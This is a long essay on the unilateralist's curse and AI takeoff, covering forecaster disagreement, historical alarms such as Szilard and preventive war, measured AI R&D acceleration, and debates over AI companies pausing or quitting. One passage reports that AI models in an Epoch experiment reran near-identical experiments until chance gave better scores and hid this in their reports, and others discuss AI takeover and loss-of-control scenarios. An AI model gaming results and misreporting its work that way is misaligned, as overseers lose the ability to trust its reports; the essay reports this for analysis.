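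The researchers then asked both groups to suppose that AI had beaten human researchers at open-ended, month-long projects. The medians rose to 20.5% and 18%, so most of their disagreement about acceleration disappeared. They still disagreed about the consequences: the experts' median chances for a set of extreme events, such as a disaster on the scale of COVID-19, were all above 18%, while the superforecasters' were all below 0.5%. A gap remained even when both groups assumed a threefold or tenfold acceleration. The two groups seem to have different assumptions about how society responds to technology, and more data on AI's abilities may not lead them to agree.

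### Shared evidence or imitation

People may also agree because they have all looked at the same good evidence. Several doctors who see a fracture on an X-ray haven't copied one another, and their agreement makes it less likely that any of them misread the picture. But they will all be wrong if the X-ray belongs to another patient. Similarly, if many people examine METR's data and reach the same conclusion, they have probably read the data correctly, but their agreement doesn't show that METR's tasks represent real work.

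Some people have examined the METR plot closely instead of simply following an authority. In the comments on *How to game the METR plot*, a METR employee replied that the exponential trend doesn't depend on the type of curve fitted to the data. Another reader had repeated the analysis with fewer assumptions and found wider margins of error but a similar trend. A researcher who helped write METR's original paper disputed parts of the criticism but agreed that the number and choice of tasks were among the measure's main weaknesses.

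The prominent figures also disagree about takeoff speed. Christiano expects a more gradual takeoff than Yudkowsky does, although forum users named both among the people they followed. Even the mid-2026 update's three authors adjust their shared model differently. Lifland makes its takeoffs faster because AI may also automate the design and production of computer chips, while another author allows for unknown delays by ruling out takeoffs shorter than six months in a quarter of the simulations. The safety leaders agreed fairly closely on dates, but their estimates of the chance that humanity would go extinct or permanently lose control of its future by 2100 ranged from 5% to 95%.

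Concern about a takeoff has also spread well beyond one community. *What if automating AI R&D triggers an intelligence explosion?* (Chan, Winter et al., 2026) has co-authors from OpenAI, Anthropic and Microsoft, as well as academics from many universities, among them Geoffrey Hinton, Yoshua Bengio and Andrew Barto. Co-authors discuss their work, so their names don't count as separate forecasts, but people with such different careers are unlikely to have absorbed the idea from a single forum. *When AI Builds AI* describes a July 2025 workshop held by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, where experts disagreed about how likely such scenarios were but still saw automated AI research as a potential source of major strategic surprise.

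Researchers could test how much of the agreement comes from imitation, most directly by collecting forecasts before people see anyone else's. If these agree as closely as forecasts made after a discussion, the discussion didn't create the agreement. The organisers of the February 2026 summit could check this roughly by comparing attendees who answered before reading the memos with those who answered afterwards. Randomly assigning what people read would be a better test. Field's 2025 survey did this for attitudes to AI risk, giving each expert one of four texts and asking the same questions before and after. Using *AI 2027* as one of the texts would show how far a single scenario changes people's expectations of a takeoff.

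Another test would have separate teams forecast from different evidence without seeing each other's results. One could use METR's time horizons, another revenue, and a third the history of other technologies. Agreement between them would be much stronger evidence than agreement between three methods set up by the same authors. It would also help to check whether other people's dates move when a well-known forecaster announces a new date without any new data. If many do, those people are probably following the forecaster.

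Finally, researchers can measure correlated errors on questions that already have answers. In the Forecasting Research Institute's *What Experts and Superforecasters Think About the Future of AI Research*, a survey from late 2025, the median expert predicted that the best AI would score 14% on a set of hard programming problems in 2026 and 33% by the end of 2030. A new OpenAI model reached 33% soon after the survey closed. Experts and superforecasters had also underestimated progress on earlier tests. So correlated errors can make people underestimate progress as well as overestimate it, and either the cautious majority or the worried minority in a vote may share a mistake.

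People can make the overlap easier to see by saying where their numbers come from. *When reporting AI timelines, be clear who you're deferring to* suggests wordings, including one for people who adopt Cotra's dates because she appears to have thought about the question more than anyone else. In a comment on *Broad Timelines*, one researcher gave a 50% chance of fully automated AI research within five years and added that deferring to other experts would not make the estimate much later. A listener can then decide how much weight to give the number and whether they have already counted its source.

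The reader who described the guru generalized the example to "Think unilaterally, act multilaterally." A group learns more from its members if they first form their own views, even unpopular ones, and combine them only when deciding on an important action. This rule fits deferring to the group's decisions better than adopting its beliefs. An employee who adopts colleagues' views on takeoff adds no information to their vote, but one who keeps a different view and accepts the result may help the group notice an error that everyone else shares.

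## How reliable are judgments that time is running out?

Someone who forms an independent view of takeoff can still be wrong about how much time is left, and in the closing-rate model that error alone can lead them to act instead of waiting. Nobody can check such judgments about AI yet, but we know the outcome of some past cases in which people believed they had one last chance to prevent a catastrophe.

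### Szilard and the secrecy of fission

The physicist Leo Szilard thought of a nuclear chain reaction in 1933, soon after fleeing Germany for England, and feared it would lead to enormously powerful bombs. According to Weart's *Scientists with a secret*, he persuaded the British government to keep his patent secret. In 1935 he proposed that nuclear physicists in a few countries share dangerous results only with each other. He expected many people to think it "premature to take some action until it will be too late". Leading British physicists thought his reaction was unworkable, and they were right about the mechanism he then had in mind.

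In January 1939 Szilard learned that uranium atoms split when neutrons hit them. If each split released more neutrons, a chain reaction might work after all, and Germany might use it. He asked Enrico Fermi, the leading nuclear physicist at Columbia University, to keep the research secret, and Fermi answered "Nuts!" Szilard later recalled that they both wanted to be conservative, but Fermi thought this meant playing down an unlikely possibility, while Szilard thought it meant preparing for it.

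By mid-March the Columbia physicists had found the extra neutrons, and German troops had occupied what was left of Czechoslovakia. Fermi still disliked secrecy but said he would go along with the majority, and the group asked a journal to hold back its papers. Szilard and his friends then won promises of support from a rival laboratory in Washington and from prominent British physicists. Niels Bohr also agreed to cooperate, although he doubted that the bomb was feasible or that the secret could be kept.

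The plan also needed Frédéric Joliot-Curie, whose team in Paris had already published the discovery of the neutrons and was now estimating how many each split released. In early April he cabled that he favored publishing. He believed in open science, and his team doubted that every laboratory would keep to an unprecedented pact proposed, as far as they knew, by two refugees. The team might lose the money it needed to develop nuclear power if others published first, and copies of secret papers would probably reach Germany anyway. A news service had also wrongly reported that an American group had beaten the French to their result.

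The French thought a bomb was many years away, if it was possible at all. They were right about the bomb that physicists then imagined, which would have needed tons of natural uranium. Nobody had yet discovered plutonium or seriously considered separating large amounts of the rare isotope uranium-235. The bombs dropped in 1945 used these two materials.

The French estimate appeared on 22 April and convinced many physicists that a chain reaction was a real possibility. Scientists in Britain and Germany alerted their governments, and official research programmes followed in both countries. Joliot-Curie's decision to publish therefore did some of the harm that Szilard had feared. It also looks like a case of the unilateralist's curse, since one group ended the secrecy that most of the others had accepted. However, the group had good reasons to doubt that the secrecy would last.

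But anyone who had taken a desperate step in April 1939 because it seemed to be the last chance would have been mistaken. In 1940 Columbia kept secret a measurement showing that carbon absorbs very few neutrons, which makes it suitable for a reactor. German scientists later concluded, wrongly, that it absorbs too many, and relied instead on a rare form of hydrogen that they could never get enough of. Szilard also persuaded a Princeton physicist to delay a paper that pointed the way to plutonium. That summer the physicist Gregory Breit set up a committee to screen papers on fission, and the American journals cooperated. The secrecy also partly backfired, because Soviet physicists noticed that famous names had vanished from the journals and guessed why.

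### Rotblat and the German bomb

Joseph Rotblat broke his silence in 1939 because he feared a German atomic bomb. He thought only the threat of retaliation would stop Hitler from using one. He joined the British project and moved to Los Alamos, the American bomb laboratory, in early 1944.

Germany did have a programme, but in 1942 the German army decided that a bomb would come too late to affect the war and gave up control of the research. The United States began its own full-scale project the same year. The Allies found clear proof of how far behind the Germans were only in late 1944, in papers they captured at Strasbourg. Rotblat left the project that December, after he heard that the Germans had abandoned their effort, but nearly all his colleagues stayed. Bostrom and colleagues add that Rotblat came to believe he had also underestimated the chance that the United States would use the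 bomb offensively.

Rotblat had good reason in 1939 to fear a German atomic bomb, but that fear had been out of date for about two years when he found out. By then the Manhattan Project no longer depended on it. Someone who takes a drastic step because of a rival should therefore keep checking on the rival, and should decide beforehand what findings would justify stopping.

### Preventive war

In the late 1940s some people argued that the United States should fight the Soviet Union, or threaten to, while it was still the only country with atomic bombs. The mathematician John von Neumann favoured an early attack. The philosopher Bertrand Russell wanted to use the threat of war to make the Soviet government accept international control of atomic energy. On this view, an early war would be terrible, but a later war between two nuclear powers would be much worse, and the time to prevent it was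 running out.

Advocates of preventive war were right about the timing of the Soviet bomb. The Central Intelligence Agency thought the Soviet Union would most probably have a bomb in mid-1953, and repeated this estimate on 20 September 1949, three weeks after the first Soviet test. President Truman's government nevertheless rejected preventive war. Even NSC-68, a secret 1950 policy paper that described Soviet power as a grave threat, argued against it.

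The two countries then got through the rest of the Cold War without a nuclear war. This doesn't prove that the danger was small, since Petrov's false alarm and several other incidents could have ended differently. But the harm from attacking was much more certain. The Harmon report, an American military study from 1949, estimated that the planned atomic attack on 70 Soviet cities could kill 2.7 million people and would not by itself make the Soviet Union surrender. The supporters of preventive war correctly judged that their opportunity was closing, but the war they recommended would still have been a catastrophe.

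### Early warnings of a pandemic

In early 2020, people who said time was short were right, and many institutions were slow to respond. On 24 January, *The Lancet* published a description of 41 patients in Wuhan with a new coronavirus. A third of them had needed intensive care. The World Health Organization declared an emergency six days later, when doctors had confirmed fewer than a hundred cases outside China. Many governments still did not have enough tests or masks in March.

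Helen Chu, a researcher in Seattle, had been collecting nasal swabs for a flu study and wanted to test them for the new virus. Officials refused permission, but her team began testing anyway in late February. They found an infected teenager who had not travelled, which showed that the virus was probably spreading locally. Her team acted unilaterally, but the testing would have done little harm if the alarm had been false.

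By March 2020, COVID-19 infections in Britain were doubling every three or four days. In June, the epidemiologist Neil Ferguson told a parliamentary committee that locking down a week earlier would have at least halved the number of deaths. People who raised the alarm about the virus could measure how quickly it was spreading and compare it with earlier epidemics, which nobody can do for an AI takeoff.

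Acting quickly on a pandemic warning can also be a mistake. In 1976, after an outbreak of swine flu at an American army base, the United States vaccinated more than 40 million people within a few months. The pandemic never came, and the vaccine appears to have caused a paralysing nerve disorder in about one recipient in 100,000.

### What a few cases can show

We can't estimate from these cases how often such alarms are right. They are famous partly because something dramatic followed, while most alarms that came to nothing are forgotten. Even in a random sample of four alarms, if two proved correct, the true share of correct alarms could be anywhere from about 7% to 93% (the 95% confidence interval). A better study would list every warning of a certain kind at the time it was made, such as every emergency the World Health Organization has declared, and then record whether each one proved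 correct.

The cases are more useful for showing where a judgment that time is short can go wrong. A person can correctly identify a danger but misjudge how soon it will arrive, or get both right and still choose the wrong response. Discussions of AI often merge three claims that should likewise be kept separate: that progress is fast, that a sudden takeoff is near, and that someone must take a particular step now.

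### How fast AI is improving

The most detailed evidence on speed comes from METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR's researchers spent eleven weeks examining Anthropic's internal data and interviewed about fifteen employees. They concluded that the company was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as it had between March 2024 and October 2025.

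In its main measurement, METR combined scores on many tests and estimated that Anthropic is improving its models 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8 (Bot Mutiny, *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast*, 2026). Other reasonable ways of analysing the data give estimates from 1.1 to 2.9, and including other companies' models gives 1.4. METR guesses that AI's own contribution to research explains about 80% of the current acceleration. Other factors probably mattered more in late 2025, when the acceleration began (Lorica, *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI*, 2026).

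Outsiders have to take much of this on trust. Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative, saying this evidence could help other developers go faster. METR adds that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations.

METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) provides similar evidence from a small experiment. Participants had eight hours to make a training program run faster, using either Anthropic's Fable 5 or its older Opus 4.6. Those with Fable 5 needed about 4.4 hours to match what the others achieved in eight. This is a large improvement between two models, but the experiment was a pilot with a single task.

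Anthropic's public statements have become more alarming as evidence has accumulated. In August it said that AI was speeding up its research, but "not yet by a factor of 2". Brinsa (2026), in *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted*, reports that the central estimate in the private version was just below two, and that METR calculated 1.97 from one of the company's indicators. In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), METR agreed that the July models posed little risk of catastrophe, but thought they might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold.

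On 10 November Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) explains that the company meets it by observing or expecting progress at twice the fastest sustained pace from before AI contributed much, with AI as the plausible cause. Anthropic based its decision on expectation. According to *Derived from Lagging Indicators* (Zinner, 2026), a document dated one day earlier said the company's newest model, Mythos 5.2, had not met the threshold, though the assessment was uncertain. The announcement is therefore a forecast by people who can see the hidden evidence, and it shouldn't count as a second measurement. It appeared in a share-sale filing, where a company has reason to impress investors but can be penalized for misleading them.

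Tests of open-ended research have had less dramatic results. *Can AI automate AI R&D yet?* (Owen and Bye, 2026) describes an experiment in which the research group Epoch AI asked two models to invent a training method as good as one that human researchers had recently published and the models had never seen. Each model had 3,000 hours of computing on specialised chips. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, apparently by copying older ideas, achieved 15% of the human method's gain after an adjustment for its slower training. Fable 5 achieved no real improvement. Both models reran nearly identical experiments until chance produced better scores, and hid or barely mentioned this in their reports. Newer models that probably knew the human method also failed to match it.

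The experiment used only one human discovery, and Owen and Bye still call recent progress "exceptionally fast". Epoch has also tested AI on its own staff's work, including graphic design and planning research. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) reports that the best models averaged 65%, whereas AI had failed every task in an earlier, smaller attempt. But none of the six leading models tested in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) met Epoch's standard for an employee.

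The claim that progress is fast is therefore well supported for tasks with clear goals, but less so for research that requires judgment about what to try. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) add in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* that the abilities most relevant to AI research are becoming harder to measure, so the uncertainty may grow at the time when people most want to reduce it.

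### From fast progress to a sudden takeoff

Progress at twice the old rate is still far from a takeoff that lasts days or months. Cotra argues that it could lead to one, because researchers must already be much more productive than the doubling suggests. A model's abilities depend on the computation used to train it multiplied by the efficiency of the training methods. If growth in the two used to contribute equally to progress, and computation keeps growing at its old rate, methods must improve three times as fast for the overall rate of progress to double.

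Better methods require both researchers' work and computation for experiments. In Cotra's simple model, if these matter equally and only the work speeds up, the work must speed up by the square of the improvement in methods. Cotra uses a two- to threefold improvement in methods, which implies a four- to ninefold speedup in the work, and then guesses about tenfold because good ideas become harder to find. Anthropic's employees informally report a gain of about twelvefold.

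Their reports don't add much support. METR (2026) criticised an earlier Anthropic staff survey for its sample size and how it framed its questions. In a 2025 trial, METR found that software developers took 19% longer when they could use AI tools, although they believed the tools made them faster. Those tools were much weaker than today's, but the trial shows that people can badly misjudge their own productivity.

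Cotra's naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year if the acceleration compounds. A simple example shows how much depends on that condition. Suppose that AI research runs at twice its old pace, and that doubling its speed again requires as much progress as two years at the old pace would produce. That doubling takes one year. If every further doubling needs the same amount of progress, the next takes six months and the one after that three months, and in theory the speed becomes infinite within two years. If each doubling needs twice as much progress as the last, each takes a year, and after three years research runs at sixteen times the old pace. If each needs four times as much, the doublings take one year, two years and four years. All three cases start from the same speed, so measuring today's speed cannot show which one will follow.

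METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop further acceleration over the next year. But *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (Mowshowitz, 2026) notes that Anthropic redacted the analysis of bottlenecks, so outsiders can't tell whether it points to continued acceleration or to a bottleneck that would stop it.

Well-informed people drew very different conclusions that month. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel wrote in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* that he now expected AI to match the best human AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Earlier in the year he had thought superintelligence was at least most of a decade away, and AI's rapid advance in mathematics was a major reason he changed his mind. In a debate on 27 November, the researcher Ege Erdil gave about a 20% chance that an intelligence explosion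 would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and his median date for full automation was 2040.

Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026), in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, agree that AI is transformative, but expect the speed of human and organisational change to limit its effects. They also see a widening gap between AI's performance on work that people can easily check and on open-ended work. This gap is a good reason not to infer too much from AI's performance in mathematics, where a computer can check a proof. Their point about organisations is less reassuring to someone who fears a takeoff, because an AI might break into computer systems or put one company far ahead of its rivals long before most organisations have learned to use it.

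### How earlier forecasts have fared

Forecasts that AI would soon match or surpass people have a long record of failure. In 1965 the economist and AI pioneer Herbert Simon predicted that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. In 1993 the writer Vernor Vinge predicted that within thirty years people would have the means to create superhuman intelligence, though he allowed for dates up to 2030. In 2016 Geoffrey Hinton said that hospitals should stop training radiologists because AI would outperform them within five years, but hospitals still train and employ them.

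Recent forecasts of particular AI abilities have more often underestimated progress than overestimated it. In 2021 a group of forecasters expected the best AI to score about 13% on a set of competition mathematics problems by mid-2022, and the actual score was about 50%. Around the same time, Christiano gave AI an 8% chance of reaching the gold medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025, and Yudkowsky gave it at least 16%. Neither said it was likely, but systems from Google DeepMind and OpenAI reached that standard in July 2025.

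The acceleration at Anthropic surprised specialists too. Mowshowitz writes that METR's team had not expected it to be substantial, and that Ryan Greenblatt had predicted a speed-up of only 1.15 to 1.3 times for the year. He puts the current pace several months ahead of *AI 2027*.

The dates people predict have tended to be too early for full automation and, in the past few years, too late for high scores on defined tests. A forecast of an imminent takeoff could contain either error, because it extrapolates from test scores to AI that can do nearly everything. Simon's failed prediction is weak evidence against today's forecasts, because he had no comparable measurements to extrapolate. The recent underestimates are also a biased sample, because people who have just been surprised tend to talk about it.

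### Whether someone must act now

Even strong evidence of a coming takeoff would not show that a particular step is urgent. Suppose someone is 95% sure that progress is fast, thinks there is a 30% chance that fast progress will soon be followed by a sudden takeoff, and thinks there is a 20% chance that, if it is, a certain step would help and would be impossible later. The chance that all three are true is only about 6%. That may be enough to justify a low-risk step, but it is a poor basis for one that could start a war.

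Forecasts of takeoff do help in estimating how long an actor can wait. If the chance to act disappears only when an intelligence explosion happens, Erdil's estimate implies a closing rate of about 0.9% a month, and a three-month vote would lose less than 3% of opportunities. A 50% chance of an explosion within a year implies a closing rate of about 5.6% a month, and the same vote would lose 16%. Both rates are well below the 10% a month in the earlier examples, so even people with quite alarming forecasts often have time to consult others.

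The chance to take a specific step may disappear well before an AI takeoff, for instance because a rival is about to deploy a system or an employee is about to lose access to evidence. An actor who says that time is short should be able to name such an event, which can't be inferred from data on the average speed of AI progress.

The data also cannot show which step to take. Chan and Huamani (2026), in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls*, report that during METR's investigation, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, urged the industry to improve its models more slowly so that safety measures could catch up. But a company that expects its rivals to ignore him could take the same evidence of acceleration as a reason to hurry.

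## AI companies: continuing alone or stopping alone

One developer can build a dangerous AI system without anyone else's permission, while a lasting halt needs every capable developer to stop. The unilateralist's curse therefore predicts too much building and the veto problem predicts too little stopping, but here these are the same mistake, because if continuing would do harm, a general halt fails exactly when at least one developer wrongly decides to continue. In the earlier example of five developers, a good halt fails for this reason 58% of the time.

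Profit and rivalry also drive the companies, so a chief executive who privately favoured a halt might still refuse to start one. Sharing evidence or holding a vote wouldn't remove those motives, but a law that bound every company might. The companies also think the outcome depends on who leads, a belief that has shaped the best-known ones since their founding.

### "Someone less careful will build it"

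In May 2015 Sam Altman wrote to Elon Musk that humanity almost certainly could not stop itself from developing AI, and that if it was going to happen anyway, it would be good for someone other than Google to do it first. The email became public years later in Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI, which the two men and several others founded as a non-profit in December 2015. In its 2018 charter, OpenAI argued that it had to be at the cutting edge because advocacy alone would not give it enough influence over how AGI affected society. It also warned that a race late in AGI's development might leave no time for safety. If a careful project with compatible values came close to AGI first, OpenAI promised to stop competing and help it.

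Anthropic began in 2021, when Dario Amodei and several colleagues left OpenAI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2*, Amodei (2026) gives a somewhat different reason for building AI. He thinks the size of the risk depends on how developers behave, and that one careful company can get the others to behave better. He calls this a "Race to the Top". For example, when recruits choose Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to tell the companies they turned down why. He says that after a few candidates do this, other companies almost always become much more interested in the practice. He denies that the strategy means rushing to build safe AI before others build unsafe AI. But he admits that it works better for a company at the front of the field, and that being there speeds up the whole field.

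Altman's argument depends on rivals carrying on regardless, and Amodei's depends on rivals imitating. Both can be right, because rivals have a reason to copy a safety practice that attracts recruits, but they can also take customers from a company that pauses. In June 2026 Anthropic asked for a way to slow or pause development if AI began improving itself too fast for society to manage, but warned that a slowdown by some developers could backfire if less cautious ones continued, according to The Irish Times' *Anthropic calls for plan to pause AI development* (2026).

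The trouble with the argument is that several companies can use it at once. Musk started xAI in 2023, and OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever co-founded Safe Superintelligence in 2024, each presenting his company as a safer alternative to the existing ones. On the figures used earlier, increasing the number of developers from one to four raises the chance that at least one wrongly takes a step worth −1 from 16% to 50%. The newcomers may make up for this if they improve everyone's standards, but the improvement has to be large. A founder's belief that his company is safer is also weak evidence that it is. If five equally safe companies each misjudge their own relative safety, independently and as often upwards as downwards, there is a 97% chance that at least one will think itself safer than the others.

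Shaya Zarkesh, an engineer who joined Anthropic in October 2024 and later led its research infrastructure team, described the effect from inside in a letter to former colleagues. The Chinese technology outlet 新智元 summarised the letter in *顶尖工程师闪辞，痛批Anthropic又当又立！满嘴AI安全，满脑子却不能输* (2026). Zarkesh still thinks the founders were sincere, but argues that once people believe they will do more good than their competitors, getting ahead starts to feel like a good deed. In Zarkesh's account, it was very hard to get approval for decisions that might make Anthropic fall behind, and easy to find reasons to relax a safety limit. Staff at first seriously debated whether to do research on AI capabilities at all. The policy later became keeping up with the frontier without speeding it up, and the company now treats AI that improves itself as a goal worth pursuing. An unwritten rule also developed to think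 as badly as possible of competitors, especially OpenAI.

This is one former employee's view, and Amodei's essays on slowing down contradict part of it. The point about competitors still matters because it would keep promises like the one in OpenAI's charter from ever taking effect. A company will never stop to help a careful rival if its staff have good reasons of their own to believe that no rival is careful.

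### The dispute over stopping alone

By November 2026 many people who feared a takeoff had lost patience with this reasoning, and Scott Alexander wrote *Against SURA* to answer them. As Mowshowitz quotes him, Alexander defines SURA as the idea that the only ethical course is to stop unilaterally and raise awareness, "with no plan for what happens if race dynamics continue anyway". On this view, companies that take alignment seriously should stop regardless of what their rivals do. Their employees should quit, even if they work on safety or think their employer is better than its competitors. A country that understands the danger should ban or heavily restrict AI progress, even if it expects others to keep racing.

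Alexander strongly prefers a global pause, which he calls Plan A, but he thinks it probably won't happen. He thinks a large share of the futures in which things go well come from Plan C, the fallback in which careful companies race ahead, use their lead for safety work, and agree among themselves to pause when AI is about to become dangerously superintelligent.

Plan A depends on public awareness, informed politicians and technology for checking compliance, while Plan C depends on having people who care about alignment inside the leading companies. Alexander objects that SURA sacrifices Plan C for Plan A, and may not even help Plan A. He thinks this because he expects that only a few leading companies need to cooperate for Plan C to work, that the best time for them to stop is late, and that the remaining companies won't stop just because a careful one has.

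The economics blogger Decker (2026), in *Three Points About AI Safety*, supports him and is more explicit about timing. Decker sees no realistic way for AI to kill everyone for at least the next three years, and thinks that a sudden takeoff is unlikely because each new model has needed exponentially more computing power. Safety precautions are expensive, so only companies with a lead and some market power can afford them. If they paused now, the trailing companies would catch up, and everyone would then take more risks. Decker therefore treats a lead as something a company can spend only once, and thinks it would be a waste to spend it this early. (Mechanize, a start-up that aims to automate work, sponsored his post. Decker says his views are independent of it.)

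The need for computing power is good evidence against a takeoff that lasts hours, but weaker evidence against one that lasts months, since better training methods can get more out of the same chips. Amodei, who sees Anthropic's internal results, is also much less relaxed about the next three years. In his September essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) worries that within 6 to 12 months a swarm of misaligned AI agents could be capable of taking over the entire internet, potentially doing hundreds of billions of dollars of damage. He agrees with Decker that a pause can come too early, and thinks that one in 2023 would have made little sense because the models were too weak to teach researchers much about alignment, but he calls today's models "an almost endless gold mine of insight". Someone could repeat Decker's argument every year, because the next models will always be more worth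 studying than the present ones. Anyone who wants to save the pause for later should therefore say what would show that the time has come.

Decker also argues that nobody will ever know for certain that alignment is solved, so a pause that waits for proof would never end. This is a fair objection to a pause with no stated end, but it applies equally to Plan C, in which the leading company must decide that its AI is safe enough to release. If "solved enough" is an acceptable standard for releasing an AI, it is also acceptable for ending a pause.

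Vitalik Buterin, the co-founder of the cryptocurrency platform Ethereum, tests Plan C by asking what happens if everyone acts that way. He takes the test from Alexander's earlier essays. In one of them, Alexander distinguished asymmetric weapons, such as logical argument, which work better for people who are right, from symmetric ones, such as violence, which work equally well for anyone. Racing to build AI first is a symmetric weapon. Buterin compares Plan C with an American entrepreneur's openly nationalist call to win the race and finds the two functionally almost the same. In both, the reasoning is that powerful AI is dangerous and we are the good side, so we should build it first. A Chinese company could reason the same way. Buterin therefore counts everyone who might think they are the good side as a relevant actor, and says their rivals would naturally respond by speeding up. He claims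 only "medium confidence in all of this".

In his answer, which Pace quotes, Alexander says he would prefer a pause that includes governments, and his second choice is a pause among the careful companies. He accepts that those companies may fail to agree, but in that case he doesn't see why the better side should surrender. He wouldn't ask Ukraine to lay down its arms because war is evil, or ask one country to scrap its nuclear weapons while its enemies keep theirs.

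Pace replies with an analogy in which firing more than a hundred nuclear weapons would cause human extinction. One country is building an arsenal so that it can threaten everyone with extinction and seize power, and another hurries to do the same thing first. Pace asks whether anyone who stopped the first country should then reward the second. In Alexander's examples, the better side's weapons or votes hold back the worse side without threatening to kill everyone, whereas in Pace's the better side creates the same danger as the worse one. Alexander's comparison is closer if a careful company's AI would be much less likely to cause a catastrophe, and Pace's is closer if the risks are similar.

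Mowshowitz agrees with Alexander that a global pause probably won't happen, that people should prepare for its failure, and that extreme forms of SURA could damage Plan C. They disagree mostly about what one more person or company should do. Mowshowitz thinks a reasonable amount of quitting and protest would probably help even Plan C, though he isn't sure. He also argues that every advance in capabilities uses up time that both plans need, so the time to prepare is already running out, partly because the careful companies are advancing capabilities too. He thinks rivals and governments may respond to a company or employee who stops and says why.

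According to Mowshowitz's summary, Alexander thinks SURA makes sense only for people who accept some combination of four claims: that alignment is nearly hopeless, at least during a race; that racing is wrong whatever its consequences; that racing wastes valuable time; and that resignations help to bring about a pause. Mowshowitz answers that SURA could be right even if all four were false, though he isn't fully convinced of the first himself. The third and fourth claims are factual, and the companies' conduct provides some evidence on them.

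### Pauses that end if nobody follows

Irving thinks a leading company has a better option than either racing or surrendering. It would announce that it has stopped its largest training runs, and perhaps its smaller capabilities research. Its staff would move to alignment work and to products based on existing models, so it would keep earning money and nobody would have to be dismissed. It would define the pause in terms of its own teams and projects, which is much easier than negotiating a definition with competitors, and say it would like to adapt the definition as others join. If they didn't join, it would resume training. Irving says Alexander admits, deep into his post, that he is arguing against a weaker version of this proposal.

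A simple comparison shows what a company would have to believe before stopping. Suppose that its AI would cause a catastrophe with probability a if it came first, and a rival's AI would do so with probability b. If the company continues, it comes first. If it stops for good, the others also stop with probability f, which removes the danger, and otherwise the rival comes first. Stopping for good is less risky than continuing if

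f > 1 − a/b.

In a conditional pause, the company resumes if nobody follows, but there is a probability d that the delay has cost it first place. The pause is less risky than continuing if

f > d(b − a)/(a + d(b − a)).

The table shows how likely the others must be to follow if the rival's AI has a 30% chance of causing a catastrophe and a failed pause has a 25% chance of making the company lose its lead.

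| Risk from the company's own AI | Chance of others following needed to stop for good | Chance needed for a conditional pause |
|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | 5% |
| 20% | 33% | 11% |
| 10% | 67% | 33% |
| 5% | 83% | 56% |

A company that is only slightly safer than its rival should try a conditional pause even if it thinks the chance of success is only 5%, but one that is six times as safe should try only if the others will probably follow. The decision depends heavily on the company's opinion of its own safety, which it has a strong motive to exaggerate. If its true risk is 25% but it believes the risk is 10%, it will refuse a pause that has a 30% chance of success, even though a 5% chance would have been enough.

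The comparison makes stopping look better than it is, because a general halt would also delay medical and economic benefits and might not remove the danger permanently. But it also assumes that a company that continues will come first, which is uncertain in a close race. If the company whose own risk is 20% has only an even chance of coming first, it should stop permanently once the others are 17% likely to follow, instead of 33%.

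A conditional pause asks less of companies than an unconditional one, but Irving does not think it would be easy to arrange. A company that promises to resume "if the others don't follow" must later decide whether they have. A rival might slow down quietly, or for its own reasons, or stop one kind of research and expand another. Irving points out that companies don't usually act on such ambiguous evidence. A fixed deadline, such as resuming after three months unless two named rivals have stopped, would make the decision simpler, but a rival that knew the deadline could just wait for it.

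Lifland (2026), in *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”*, recommends a similar approach between countries. He would pause AI research and development as soon as possible, to gain time and to show China that the offer to slow down is serious, and then try very hard to negotiate an international slowdown. He would resume only if the talks failed and China's government seemed determined to race, and then as slowly as possible without losing. He thinks only an international slowdown could make the risk very small, because making superintelligence safe would take many years of slowdown and the American lead is much shorter than that.

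The same arithmetic is a serious problem for Plan C. Amodei thinks even one or two extra years of alignment work could greatly reduce the risk. But he says the leading American companies are rarely more than a few months apart and rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese models. CA23 (2026), in *Comments on Anthropic's Strategy*, expects Anthropic to have less than a month of lead left when it wants to use it. No company's own lead would provide the extra year or two, so Plan C is sufficient only if alignment needs much less time than that, or if several companies pool their leads by stopping together.

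### Quitting

An employee can stop alone more easily than a company can. In September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic, saying that AI companies were gambling with people's lives. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science there, replied publicly that Coxon was right and that Anthropic had no plan yet (Stanciuc, 2026, *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives*).

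Resignation is not a typical case of the curse, even though thousands of people could do what Coxon did. One person's departure has little effect on anyone else, and the person can usually find another job in the field if the fear proves wrong. The company can also hire a replacement, so a single resignation hardly slows its work. Quitting becomes drastic only if the employee also reveals something dangerous, or if so many people leave at once that the company loses its lead.

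Alexander worries that the researchers who leave will be the ones most likely to object to dangerous work. Suppose a company has 100 researchers, of whom 30 would object to a dangerous training run. If 20 of the objectors resign, the share who would object falls from 30% to 12.5% (10 of the remaining 80). The company's decisions would then get worse, even if each of the 20 was right to leave. The loss is greatest if those decisions depend on internal debate. If arguments for slowing down rarely succeeded anyway, as Zarkesh describes, the loss is small and the objectors may have more influence outside.

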